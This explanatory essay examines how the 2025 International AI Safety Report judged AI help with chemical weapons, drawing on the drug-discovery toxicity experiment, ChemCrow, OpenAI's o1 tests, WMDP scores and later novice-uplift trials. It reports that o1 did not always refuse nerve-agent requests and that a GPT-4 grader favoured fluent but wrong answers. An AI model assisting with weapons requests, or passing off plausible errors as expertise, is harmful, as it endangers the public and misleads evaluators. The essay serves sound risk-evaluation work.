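# How the 2025 International AI Safety Report assessed AI help with chemical weapons

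## What does the 2025 report say about AI and chemical weapons?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses, and which techniques might reduce them. It originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report. An interim version came out in May 2024. The full report appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before another summit in Paris, and a second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed a year later.

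Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 report, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The writers had full discretion over the content, and they recommend no policies. They ran no experiments of their own, so the report is a literature review with unusually broad backing, and its claims are as reliable as the studies they rest on. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, commented on the text before publication. The list of reviewers does not include OpenAI, whose tests supply much of the evidence on weapons.

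The 2025 International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes chatbots and also broadly capable models trained on scientific data, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact. The broad scope matters for chemistry because chatbots that answer questions in text and design tools that propose or evaluate molecules help different people with different things.

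### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a new tool adds beyond the risk from tools people already have, such as the internet. A chatbot might describe dangerous chemistry accurately and still give no uplift, if the user could have found the same description with a search engine in an afternoon. To measure uplift, researchers therefore need to compare people who have the AI with similar people who don't.

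Bengio and colleagues add a caution about marginal risk. If a company or regulator compares each new model only with what came just before, each increase in risk may look small while the total grows large, and society ends up with a technology it would never have accepted all at once. They call this the "boiling frog" problem. To address it, they say somebody has to set a tolerable level of risk first and measure the increases against that.

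### What counts as a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it on behalf of 193 member states. Under Article I, *General Obligations*, each state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any it has.

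Under Article II of the treaty, as the OPCW publishes it, a toxic chemical or an ingredient used to produce it is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of where it came from or how it was made. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons.

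The OPCW explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that this "general purpose criterion" applies whether or not a chemical is on any of the treaty's lists. The same chemical can be a lawful industrial supply or a chemical weapon, depending on its intended use. The criterion also covers new molecules proposed by AI design tools, which are not on any list but are still chemical weapons if someone makes them to hurt people.

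Toxins fall under two treaties at once. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism, or a synthetic imitation of one. Its origin ties it to biology, but it behaves more like a chemical. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in a United Nations note on the Biological Weapons Convention, points out that toxins are not alive and cannot reproduce, so they harm only the people exposed to them and cannot cause a disease that spreads from person to person. He adds that artificial synthesis brings some toxins even closer to chemical weapons.

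The CWC therefore covers toxins as toxic chemicals, and its lists name two of them, ricin and saxitoxin. The Biological Weapons Convention also covers toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had linked chemical and biological weapons, and by the late 1960s the link was holding up talks on a fuller ban. Tuzmukhamedov recounts that negotiators agreed in 1971 to deal with biological and toxin weapons first and leave chemical ones for later. The biological treaty entered into force in 1975 without any system for checking compliance, which the later chemical treaty did include.

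The categories "chemical" and "biological" overlap in the 2025 report. It refers to AI-generated instructions for "pathogens and toxins", and toxins legally belong to both categories, even where the people who ran the tests considered them biology tests.

### From plan to release

The report covers chemical weapons in section 2.1.4, "Biological and chemical attacks". It groups the two kinds of weapons because their materials are relatively easy to get and information about them is widely available. It considers the risk of AI spreading nuclear and radiological weapons lower, mainly because the materials are so hard to get.

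The 2025 International AI Safety Report organises the evidence around a diagram of how a laboratory or company typically develops a chemical or biological product. The stages are planning the work, acquiring materials, designing the product, building and testing it, producing and formulating it in quantity, and releasing or delivering it. A weapons maker follows much the same steps. The report examines what AI contributes at each stage, usually for either novices, who typically have at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, or experts, who typically have a PhD or more.

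#### Planning

The International AI Safety Report states that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can produce detailed plans for making chemical and biological weapons that are better than those of people with a relevant PhD. Most of the underlying information was already public because the same science is used in medicine and industry. The models help novices by pulling scattered material together faster than a person could with the internet alone. For experts, the report relies on OpenAI's conclusion that its o1 models could meaningfully help with the operational planning of known threats.

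However, OpenAI reached that conclusion about biological threats, and the comparison with PhD-level plans was also biological. The claim therefore has much weaker support for chemical threats than for biological ones. The remaining barrier at this stage is execution, since a novice with a good plan may still lack the expertise, materials and manual skill to carry it out. OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices at all.

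#### Acquisition

Controls on dangerous materials and some of their precursors have long been one of the main defences against chemical weapons. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that AI can weaken this defence in some cases, because skilled chemists can sometimes find alternative routes to a chemical weapon that avoid the controlled materials, and general-purpose AI can help them search for these routes.

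It is hard to say how much can be concluded from this. The 2025 report itself qualifies its claims with "in some instances" and "some chemical weapons", and the person in its example is already a skilled chemist. It does conclude that AI lowers barriers to access in this area, and it mentions accidents as well as misuse among the consequences. But most of its discussion of acquisition is about how companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, which has no bearing on conventional chemical agents. The remaining barriers are the chemist's skill and whatever the controls still catch.

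#### Design

The 2025 International AI Safety Report addresses chemistry most directly when it discusses design, where AI mainly helps experts. Pharmaceutical researchers use AI to propose molecules that act strongly and precisely on a target in the body, and the same precision could help someone who wants to do harm. The report cites research in which scientists repurposed a tool meant to reduce toxicity to increase it instead, and notes that other researchers have built tools specifically for creating toxins. Some developers restrict their design tools to trusted partners, while others release them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall.

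One number in the section bears directly on chemicals. The best accuracy in predicting how proteins interact with small molecules rose from 42% to 90% during 2024, and the International AI Safety Report notes that these molecules include both medicines and chemical weapons. However, the number only measures how well a model predicts a structure, which is some way from designing a usable poison and further still from making one.

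Many of these tools were too complex for novices. Developers had begun to connect some of them to chatbots and AI agents so that users could ask for a design in ordinary language. The International AI Safety Report clearly treats this as a way that expert capability might reach less skilled people, but it found that, as of the end of 2024, using the combination well still took technical knowledge.

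#### Building and testing

Much of what a chemist or biologist needs to turn a design into a substance is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The 2025 report accepts that language models can help plan and guide laboratory work, and says that evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of people with PhDs 80% of the time. However, a novice following o1's instructions might be hurt, because the report also found that they often left out critical safety information, such as when an experiment would produce something explosive or when to wear protective equipment.

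No one had published a test of how well novices perform in the laboratory with a model's help, so the 2025 International AI Safety Report describes the credibility of the risk at this stage as a matter of substantial debate.

Automation could make tacit knowledge a much weaker barrier to weapons development if it replaced enough of the manual work. Researchers refine a product in repeated cycles of designing, building, testing and learning, and "self-driving" laboratories can run these cycles without a person. One completed 20 rounds of improvement in two months, compared with the six to twelve months that manual work would have taken. Robots can also capture some of the fine movements that people otherwise spend years learning. But machines still broke down, full automation remained difficult, and nobody had systematically tested robots on the laboratory skills needed to develop biological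 weapons. The 2025 International AI Safety Report mentions no equivalent test for chemical weapons.

#### Mass production, formulation and release

Making a small amount of a chemical agent is a different problem from making a large amount, keeping it stable and dispersing it effectively. State weapons programmes, with far more money and staff than any novice, have failed at these steps. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes them as still technically complex, but says that AI applications in biotechnology are lowering some of the barriers.

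The report's examples for the last stages are again mostly biological. Models trained on protein data have made proteins more efficient, more stable and easier to produce, which would matter for a protein toxin but not for most chemical agents. Simple AI models can give basic support with formulation, the step that puts a product into a form fit for delivery, and language models can help someone plan a release. One recent model scored 100% on simulated production tasks and 80% on simulated delivery tasks, but details of the tests were unavailable, and the International AI Safety Report says it is unclear how well they capture the practical difficulties. For conventional chemical agents, the claimed help with these stages is therefore limited to advice and planning, and the physical work is largely unchanged.

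### The overall judgement

In their summary of the section, Bengio and colleagues say growing evidence shows general-purpose AI helping science while "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development for both novices and experts". But they add that the practical usefulness of the models' instructions to novices "remains uncertain", and that "substantial expertise and resources remain necessary barriers". They describe AI's real-world impact on developing and using such weapons as unclear.

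The 2025 International AI Safety Report expects AI to lower "some barriers" to chemical weapons, but not all of them. It expects novices to get help with making or obtaining existing weapons, and experts to get help with designing more dangerous or more targeted ones, or with making existing ones with less effort. The report does not estimate the likelihood of a chemical attack.

The report is not entirely consistent about how much AI helps novices. In one sentence in the body of the section, it describes AI as "helping novices" to create or access existing weapons, qualified only by the statement that the evidence "suggests" this. In the section's summary, it calls the practical benefit to novices uncertain. The summary fits the evidence better, because nobody had published results for novices working in a laboratory.

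The executive summary, which is all that many policymakers will have read, is more restrained about capability. It says recent systems have "some ability" to give instructions and troubleshooting advice for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons, and to make it easier to design new toxic compounds. It adds that a real attempt would still take substantial further resources and expertise, and that secrecy around much of the research prevents a full assessment. It also says that one AI company had raised its risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". The company was OpenAI, and the report describes the rating as one of biological risk.

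### The Chair's note on o3

Work on the report's text ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. The model did markedly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and on some of them it outperformed many, but not all, human experts. Bengio wrote that until recently he had thought its result on one abstract reasoning test was out of reach.

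Bengio asked readers to remember, when using the report's risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote them. The warning applies to weapons in particular. A symbol in the summary box of section 2.1.4 directs readers to the note, and Bengio observed that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks, though he did not mention chemical attacks. He also did not say that o3 had made any weapon easier to build. There was no evidence yet about its effects in the real world, and no information that would confirm or rule out major new risks.

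## Which studies did the report rely on, and what do they show about chemistry?

Very little of the evidence in the 2025 report's section on biological and chemical attacks comes from chemistry. The section adds 63 works to the bibliography and, going by their titles, only five are mainly about chemistry or chemical weapons. One is a history of drugs as chemical weapons, and another proposes a way to protect the norm against such weapons. The other three are experiments with AI. One redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules, one connected a language model to chemistry software, and one used a system that planned and ran its own chemical experiments. Most of the remaining works are about viruses, proteins, DNA or biosecurity policy.

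Two sources are harder to classify. A 2024 tool for generating conotoxins, the poisons of cone snails, belongs to both chemistry and biology, as toxins generally do. The report cites Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities as an example of risk assessments that focus on catastrophes such as pandemics and overlook chemical weapons, not as evidence of what AI can do in chemistry.

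### Designing toxic molecules

The best-known of the three experiments began as preparation for a talk on how people could misuse AI for drug discovery, as Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. His company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, was preparing the talk for a conference that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, convenes. The company already owned a machine-learning model that invents molecules, and normally used it to look for medicines with low toxicity. For the talk, its researchers changed the model's settings to look for high toxicity instead.

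In March 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a three-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* describing an exercise in which a drug discovery AI model designed deadly chemicals. The model was producing these designs in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022) gives the total as 40,000 candidates.

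Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* correctly describes the 40,000 molecules as "predicted to have potent activity as chemical weapons". Urbina and colleagues did not synthesize any of them. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, especially for a molecule unlike the ones a model learned from, and even a correct prediction does not solve the problems of manufacture and release. The experiment shows that generating candidates had become fast and easy for people who already had the software and knew how to use it.

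King's College London, where Lentzos works, called the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). But Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", adding "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This argument about marginal risk is a good one for terrorists, since a group that can't make a known agent gains little from a list of unknown ones. It has less force for a state weapons programme that has chemists and wants something new.

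The experiment is also an awkward fit for a report about general-purpose AI, because the model was a specialised tool from before ChatGPT and its users were professional molecule designers. Bengio and colleagues write that "research studies" have repurposed such tools, but they cite only this one. It supports their claim that AI can help experts with design, but provides no evidence about chatbots or novices.

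### Planning and carrying out a synthesis

ChemCrow is the experiment that comes closest to linking chatbots with laboratory chemistry. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including literature search, software for planning reactions and a connection to a robotic laboratory run by IBM Research. GPT-4 received a list of the tools and what each one did. It then reasoned about the task, called a tool and used the result to choose its next step, and repeated this process until it had an answer.

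Given short instructions from a user, ChemCrow planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three known catalysts, and the robotic laboratory made all four. When the laboratory's software rejected a procedure, for example for using too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until it passed. ChemCrow also helped people find a new light-absorbing molecule. They had asked for peak absorption at 369 nanometres, and the molecule they made peaked at 336, which Bran and colleagues considered approximately right.

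In the ChemCrow study, expert chemists also graded answers from ChemCrow and from GPT-4 alone on a range of chemical tasks. GPT-4 did better on easy tasks, such as describing how to make a common painkiller, where it could largely rely on memory. On harder tasks the chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, because GPT-4 kept getting facts wrong. But when a second copy of GPT-4 graded the answers, it scored GPT-4's higher, as they were more fluent and looked more complete. So in 2023 a leading chatbot could sound more competent at chemistry than it was, and much of ChemCrow's ability came from specialised software that chemists had built.

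Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts, which is plausible because users can make a request in plain English instead of operating a collection of difficult programs. But the main text of their paper describes no trial in which novices used it, and the laboratory work took place on a professional platform. They note that human operators and expert chemists closely supervise such platforms.

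The 2025 report cites ChemCrow three times in its weapons section, under two reference numbers because the work appeared both at a workshop and in a journal. It cites the journal version to support the accurate statement that developers are connecting chatbots to design tools, and a forecast that AI agents will play a growing role in laboratory automation. The workshop version is its only source for a much more worrying claim, that general-purpose AI can help people find alternative ways of acquiring dangerous agents.

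ChemCrow is weak support for the claim about acquisition. A system that can plan one way of making a molecule can in principle plan another, which is presumably the reasoning behind the claim. But Bran and colleagues synthesized only harmless or ordinary research compounds, and their main text reports no attempt to obtain a restricted chemical or find a substitute for one. In their example of a request involving a controlled chemical, ChemCrow stops and issues a warning. The claim may well be true, but it is an inference from a general ability, and the report presents it as something that "evidence shows".

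The remaining chemical experiment, by Boiko and colleagues (2023), has a smaller role in the report. According to *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023), they combined several language models with tools for searching the web, reading documents and running code into a system that could design, plan and carry out experiments. The survey's examples are the synthesis of ibuprofen and two standard reactions for joining molecules. Bengio and colleagues cite the work as an example of automated laboratories and of the growing role of AI agents in them, but draw no conclusion from it about chemical weapons. It does show that the automation described in the report had reached chemistry as well as biology.

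### Were the plans better than those of experts?

The 2025 report claims that language models plan "chemical and biological weapons" better than people with a relevant PhD. The support for this claim comes from OpenAI's tests of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and not from any of the experiments above. The report's chart of those results mentions "biological and chemical weapons tasks" in its heading, but it labels all six of its measures for language models "bioweapon".

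OpenAI (2024) reports the tests under the heading "Biological Threat Creation" in its September 2024 system card for o1, a document setting out a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI says it concentrated on biology because it had the lowest barriers to entry of the catastrophic risks in its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category. Forty-four biology experts made 5,575 comparisons, each between a model's answer and a human expert's answer to the same question about making a biological threat. They chose the better answer on accuracy, ease of understanding, and how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. The table shows how often they preferred the model's answer.

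| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |

The human answers set a fairly high standard. For the o1 comparisons, OpenAI drew each one at random from the three best that experts had written with the internet alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the earlier experiment that produced these answers, in which experts and novices used either the internet or a version of GPT-4o. The result is therefore impressive for biology, and it differs from earlier studies by RAND and OpenAI, which had found no significant gain over the internet in biological planning.

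The 2025 report simplifies what OpenAI measured. The 72% it gives as the rate at which judges preferred o1's plans is o1-preview's score for accuracy. The 80% it gives for laboratory instructions is a different model's score for ease of execution. That model, o1-mini, scored barely above 50% on understanding. The judges only read the answers, and nobody tested the procedures in a laboratory, so a procedure that looked easy to carry out might still fail. The scores also come from research versions without the safety training that OpenAI gave the public models, which refused to answer at some stages.

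The report adds that o1 gave details that expert evaluators could not find online. This claim comes from a separate exercise in which six biologists used o1-preview for a week. All six found that it sped up their searches, and two said it was significantly helpful for providing information they wouldn't have found online.

OpenAI did run some chemistry tests, but it left the results out of the card. The tests it lists are the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, and a set of questions on the structures of organic molecules. The published evidence on chemistry is in an appendix, where outside scientists summarise what they found when they explored the model's abilities. They judged it significantly better than existing models at planning biological experiments, with protocols thorough enough for novices, but were much less impressed by its chemistry.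 The model didn't always refuse requests to make nerve agents, but they wrote that this posed no significant risk because the model was "not capable of synthesis planning".

The 2025 report should have included that judgement, because it is specifically about chemical weapons and supports the opposite conclusion to the comparison with PhDs, for which the report cites the same document. The report does use the same appendix elsewhere, since the report's warning about missing safety information matches what the scientists found when they asked for chemistry protocols. The scientists were also well placed to judge, since the outside testers whom OpenAI thanks by name include Andrew White and Sam Cox, who helped build ChemCrow.

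OpenAI's categories probably contributed to the confusion between biology and chemistry. OpenAI gave o1 a single "medium" rating for CBRN threats as a whole, although the finding behind it, that o1 could help experts with planning, was about biological threats. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also broadens the finding, describing it as help for trained experts in planning a CBRN attack. The post argues that the tests don't show whether o1-preview could help a novice.

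An updated edition of the card, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), came out on 5 December, the day work on the 2025 report's text ended. Its heading had become "Chemical and Biological Threat Creation", but nine of the ten tests it lists were still about biology. In the tenth, biosecurity and chemistry experts from the company Signature Science tried to use o1 to help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of the 34 scenarios medium risk, 12 low risk, and none high or critical. The model was good at bringing together published work, but the experts found no significant uplift in designing new and feasible threats beyond what existing resources offered. OpenAI doesn't separate the chemical scenarios from the biological ones.

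The December edition also describes a biology test in which models had to explain in their own words what was wrong with a common laboratory protocol. Every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. A model could therefore write instructions that biologists preferred and still be worse than most of them at working out why an experiment had failed.

### Would the result carry over to chemistry?

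Some of the findings about biology probably apply to chemistry too. The six biologists valued o1 mainly for searching and combining the literature quickly, which should help a chemist about as much as a biologist. Signature Science's experts saw the same strength in scenarios that included chemical weapons. OpenAI also warns that its tests give only a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompting, further training or longer use might bring out abilities that the testers missed.

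But the 72% would hold in chemistry only if o1 knew chemistry about as well as it knew biology, and the outside scientists' assessment suggests it didn't. One plausible reason is that a synthesis plan depends on getting the structure of each molecule exactly right, and Bran and colleagues note that GPT-4 could not consistently turn a chemical's formal name into its structure. o1 was a stronger model, and ChemCrow shows that software can make up for this weakness, so the model needs to be tested together with its tools. The outside scientists wrote that more work was needed to establish how well such combinations performed on dangerous tasks.

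A chemistry test would also need different questions. OpenAI's questions followed the stages of making a biological weapon, including "magnification", or producing more of the agent. Microbes multiply by themselves under the right conditions, but a chemist has to manufacture every gram. A model's good advice about growing an organism is therefore not evidence that it can give good advice about producing a chemical in quantity. Chemists might also be harder or easier for a model to outperform than biologists, depending on how much they can find online.

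Even with suitable questions, someone would have to catch the mistakes in the answers. The GPT-4 grader in the ChemCrow study favored fluent but wrong answers, and only the chemists noticed the errors. OpenAI's testers found o1-preview more convincing than GPT-4o in certain domains because its answers were more detailed, which could lead people to trust its errors. OpenAI also says that its tests for made-up facts did not cover some fields, such as chemistry.

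The evidence Bengio and colleagues cite supports the claim that o1 wrote better answers about biological threats than experts did. It also makes it reasonable to say that o1 might speed up the research behind a chemical plan. But it gives no good grounds for saying that o1's plans for chemical weapons were better than a chemist's, and the most direct evidence in their source suggests that they were not better.

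### Models since o1

GPT-4 and o1 are old models, and their failures in chemistry are weak evidence of what current ones can do. In the September 2024 tests, the o1 models did poorly on questions about the "ideation" stage of a biological threat. By August 2025, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), versions of two open-weight models that OpenAI had trained not to refuse seemed able to bring together information on all five stages, as did competing models. OpenAI's versions could also browse the web. This is clear progress, but the questions were still about biology, so the results don't test the chemical half of the 2025 report's claim.

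OpenAI has taken precautions ahead of its published evidence on chemistry. It decided to treat *ChatGPT agent*, a system that can browse the web and run code, as having "High" capability in the biological and chemical domain, although it said it lacked definitive evidence of the kind of help that would justify the rating. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers also added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

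## Why did chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones, and what was left unknown?

The *International AI Safety Report* covers biological and chemical attacks in one section, but most of that section is about biology. The key findings at the front of the report list biological attacks, but not chemical ones, among the emerging risks of AI. The section's summary ends with a warning about "evaluating and managing biological risks", and the section's definitions include biosecurity but no chemical equivalent.

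The section's chart of test results leans just as heavily toward biology. Of its eleven measures, six are bioweapon scores for language models, including one that rose from 15% for GPT-4o to 80% for o1 on questions about releasing a weapon. Four show how well models such as AlphaFold 3 predict what proteins bind to, and one shows how well a specialised model predicts mutations in pandemic viruses. The only measure that touches on chemistry is one of the four protein-binding scores, which covers how proteins bind small molecules.

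Bengio and colleagues write that biological weapons have received the most attention at AI safety summits because the materials and information are accessible. But the same is true of chemical weapons, so accessibility can't explain the difference. Later in the section, they acknowledge that treaties oblige states to prevent any chemical or biological weapon, while AI risk assessments often cover only catastrophes such as pandemics and leave out the spread of chemical weapons and toxins. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to much of their own section.

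### Is it reasonable to put biology first?

The best reason for giving chemical weapons less attention is that they are likely to harm fewer people than a contagious disease, which can spread beyond those first exposed. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, far more than any chemical attack has. So if AI made an engineered pandemic even slightly more likely, that could add more expected harm than a much larger increase in chemical attacks.

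Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a safety assessment of 18 language models, puts biological threats first because of their cost-effectiveness, ease of concealment, potential virulence and capacity to disrupt society, and adds chemical risks for completeness. The argument that biological weapons could cause harm on a larger scale only supports prioritising diseases that pass from person to person. It doesn't apply to toxins, or to bacteria such as anthrax that rarely spread between people.

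However, people have carried out deadly chemical attacks. Iraq's government killed thousands of people with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen. The cult had also tried to use biological weapons, with no known deaths. For a small group that wants to kill dozens of people, chemical weapons may be more realistic than biological ones, and modest AI help could matter more with them.

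The legal duties also don't depend on the number of victims. A company may rank threats by how many people they could kill, but a government that has joined both treaties can't meet its obligations by guarding against pandemics alone. The larger possible death toll from biological weapons justifies spending more on biology, but not leaving chemistry almost untested. Many of the methods used to test for biological risks would also work for chemical ones, with different questions and experts.

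### Secrecy and legal limits

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that there was much they didn't know, partly because of secrecy. Confidentiality agreements cover some of the evidence, governments classify more of it, and researchers withhold results for fear of pointing people towards promising ways to make a weapon. The public record may therefore understate or overstate the danger. Later work hasn't solved this, and secrecy also limits what the tests can cover. Shanghai AI Lab had no access to the more hazardous private question sets, and the public set it used for chemistry leaves out the most sensitive material.

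The law also limits testing. To find out whether a design tool's molecules work, somebody has to make and test them, which is mostly forbidden for weapons. Bengio and colleagues expected treaty commitments to constrain any direct assessment of whether such tools help with toxin weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits research on protection, so a government laboratory could do some of this work, but it would be unlikely to publish the results. The public evidence will probably always consist of proxy tests, which measure related knowledge or the quality of written plans.

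### What do the knowledge tests measure?

In January 2025 there were few standard tests of whether AI could help with chemical weapons. One was the chemistry section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 408 four-option questions on knowledge that someone might use to obtain and deploy chemical weapons or explosives. OpenAI had not reported o1's score on this section.

Shanghai AI Lab published scores in July 2025. In the chemistry part, every model it tested beat the human expert baseline of 43.3%, with scores from 53.2% to 79.4%. In the biology part, the expert baseline was 60.5% and the models scored between 71.6% and 87.7%. The top score was lower in chemistry than in biology, but it beat the expert baseline by a wider margin.

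"Better than experts" is less alarming than it sounds because the expert baseline is low. It comes from two people who answered from memory, and guessing alone would score 25%. Chemists specialise, and nobody remembers everything from procurement to toxicology. In practice, both experts and novices would look things up. The laboratory concludes that models are lowering barriers for attackers, but its own list of limitations weakens that conclusion. There, it notes that GPT-4 had answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly while studies of several models found no significant uplift over the internet.

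The models were much worse at judging what is poisonous. On a test of predicting whether molecules are toxic, the best model scored 62.9%, compared with 91.0% on a similar test for proteins. On 675 questions about chemical toxicity and safety, none reached 48%. These abilities are closer to what a person would need to design a new agent, and they were weak in mid-2025.

Shanghai AI Lab also tested whether models would refuse dangerous requests. It concluded that safeguards were weaker in chemistry than in biology, but its results were mixed. It tested 21 configurations, including some models both with and without extended reasoning. On openly harmful questions, 17 of the 21 refused more than half the time in biology, but only one did in chemistry. On a second test, with longer and more disguised requests, 18 of the 21 refused more often in chemistry. The differences between the two fields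 may come from the questions as much as from the safeguards.

WMDP was still in use in late 2026, when the American developer Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four tests of biological knowledge, two tasks in which the model uses software tools to work with DNA, a test of refusals and a trial with human participants. Its chemistry section has only WMDP, on which Beam scored 62.4% and other open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%.

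Even this one chemical test probably understates the models' knowledge. In the biology tests, Reflection AI let each model reason at its highest setting. In the chemistry test, it measured which of the letters A to D had the highest probability of coming next, so the models couldn't reason before answering. This might explain why a DeepSeek model from 2025 scored 78.9% in Shanghai, higher than any of the newer models in Reflection AI's test. Reflection AI concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". A multiple-choice score can't establish that, though Reflection AI also refers to outside testing.

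### Does AI help novices plan a chemical attack?

Knowledge tests don't account for the person using the model. Bengio and colleagues complained that evaluators used "novice" for anyone from a member of the public to a science graduate, and "expert" for anyone from a new PhD to a specialist with decades of experience. Some evaluators didn't define the words at all. Without definitions, we can't tell how much a model helps or how many people it could help.

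The most informative chemical study since then is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. It defined a non-expert separately for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In chemistry, participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have a degree in it. The team recruited 527 people, about 137 of them for chemistry, and asked them to write plans for a fictional attack.

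In the chemical scenario, participants planned an attack by a lone person with $7,500 and a goal of at least 100 casualties. One group planned with a search engine on the first day, then revised its plans with a pre-release AI model on the second. Another group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. At least two specialists in the science and two in terrorism or security graded each plan, without knowing which participants had used AI.

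Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for "material" uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to make a statistically significant difference of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people improving an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The table shows the results for plans written with the model's help. The likelihoods are the experts' estimates, and where the panels' averages differed, the table shows the lowest.

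| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Model's instructions rated expert-level | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Likelihood of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Likelihood of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | Not assessed |

The chemical results illustrate marginal risk. Experts rated the model's instructions as equal to a specialist teacher's in 69% of cases, yet the chemistry in plans people made with the model was not detectably better than in plans made with a search engine. Either the internet was already good enough, or the participants couldn't use the better advice.

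The one hint that the model helped with chemistry came when people used it to revise their plans. The operational side, such as avoiding detection, improved by nearly enough to meet the standard. But no group spent a second day revising without AI, so some of that improvement may have come from having more time.

The study found no material uplift, but it could have missed a moderate effect because each chemical group had only around 45 people and the correction for multiple comparisons was strict. It also tested a single model, which Gupta and colleagues do not name, and a stronger one might do better. Still, the study provides direct evidence about chemical weapons and novices, which the 2025 report did not have.

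The last row of the table is also relevant to whether biology should get priority. Experts thought the chemical plans were about four times as likely as the biological ones to cause mass casualties. The chemical figure was above the benchmark that Gupta and colleagues had set from the record of real attacks, while the biological figure was below its benchmark. These are guesses about plans that nobody carried out, and they don't cover the number of deaths beyond the first hundred casualties. But they support the view that chemistry is the more likely route for a poorly funded amateur.

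Reflection AI ran a human trial only in biology, and it was much weaker. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, half with Beam and half with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. No group used the internet alone. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for most of that group's total.

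A trial like this can show whether a new model is more dangerous than its rival, but not how much more help either model gives than a search engine. It is therefore open to the "boiling frog" problem that Bengio and colleagues had warned about.

### From plans to laboratory work

For biology, Hong and colleagues (2026) have since run the laboratory trial that the 2025 report lacked, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In this randomized trial of 153 novices, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks.

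This is reassuring about tacit knowledge, at least for the models of that time, but its implications for chemistry are less clear. Biologists have to keep living material alive and uncontaminated, while chemists have to control reactions and avoid poisoning or burning themselves, and a model might explain one set of skills better than the other. There appears to be no published equivalent study in chemistry. The treaty wouldn't prevent one, since novices could make harmless compounds that require similar skills.

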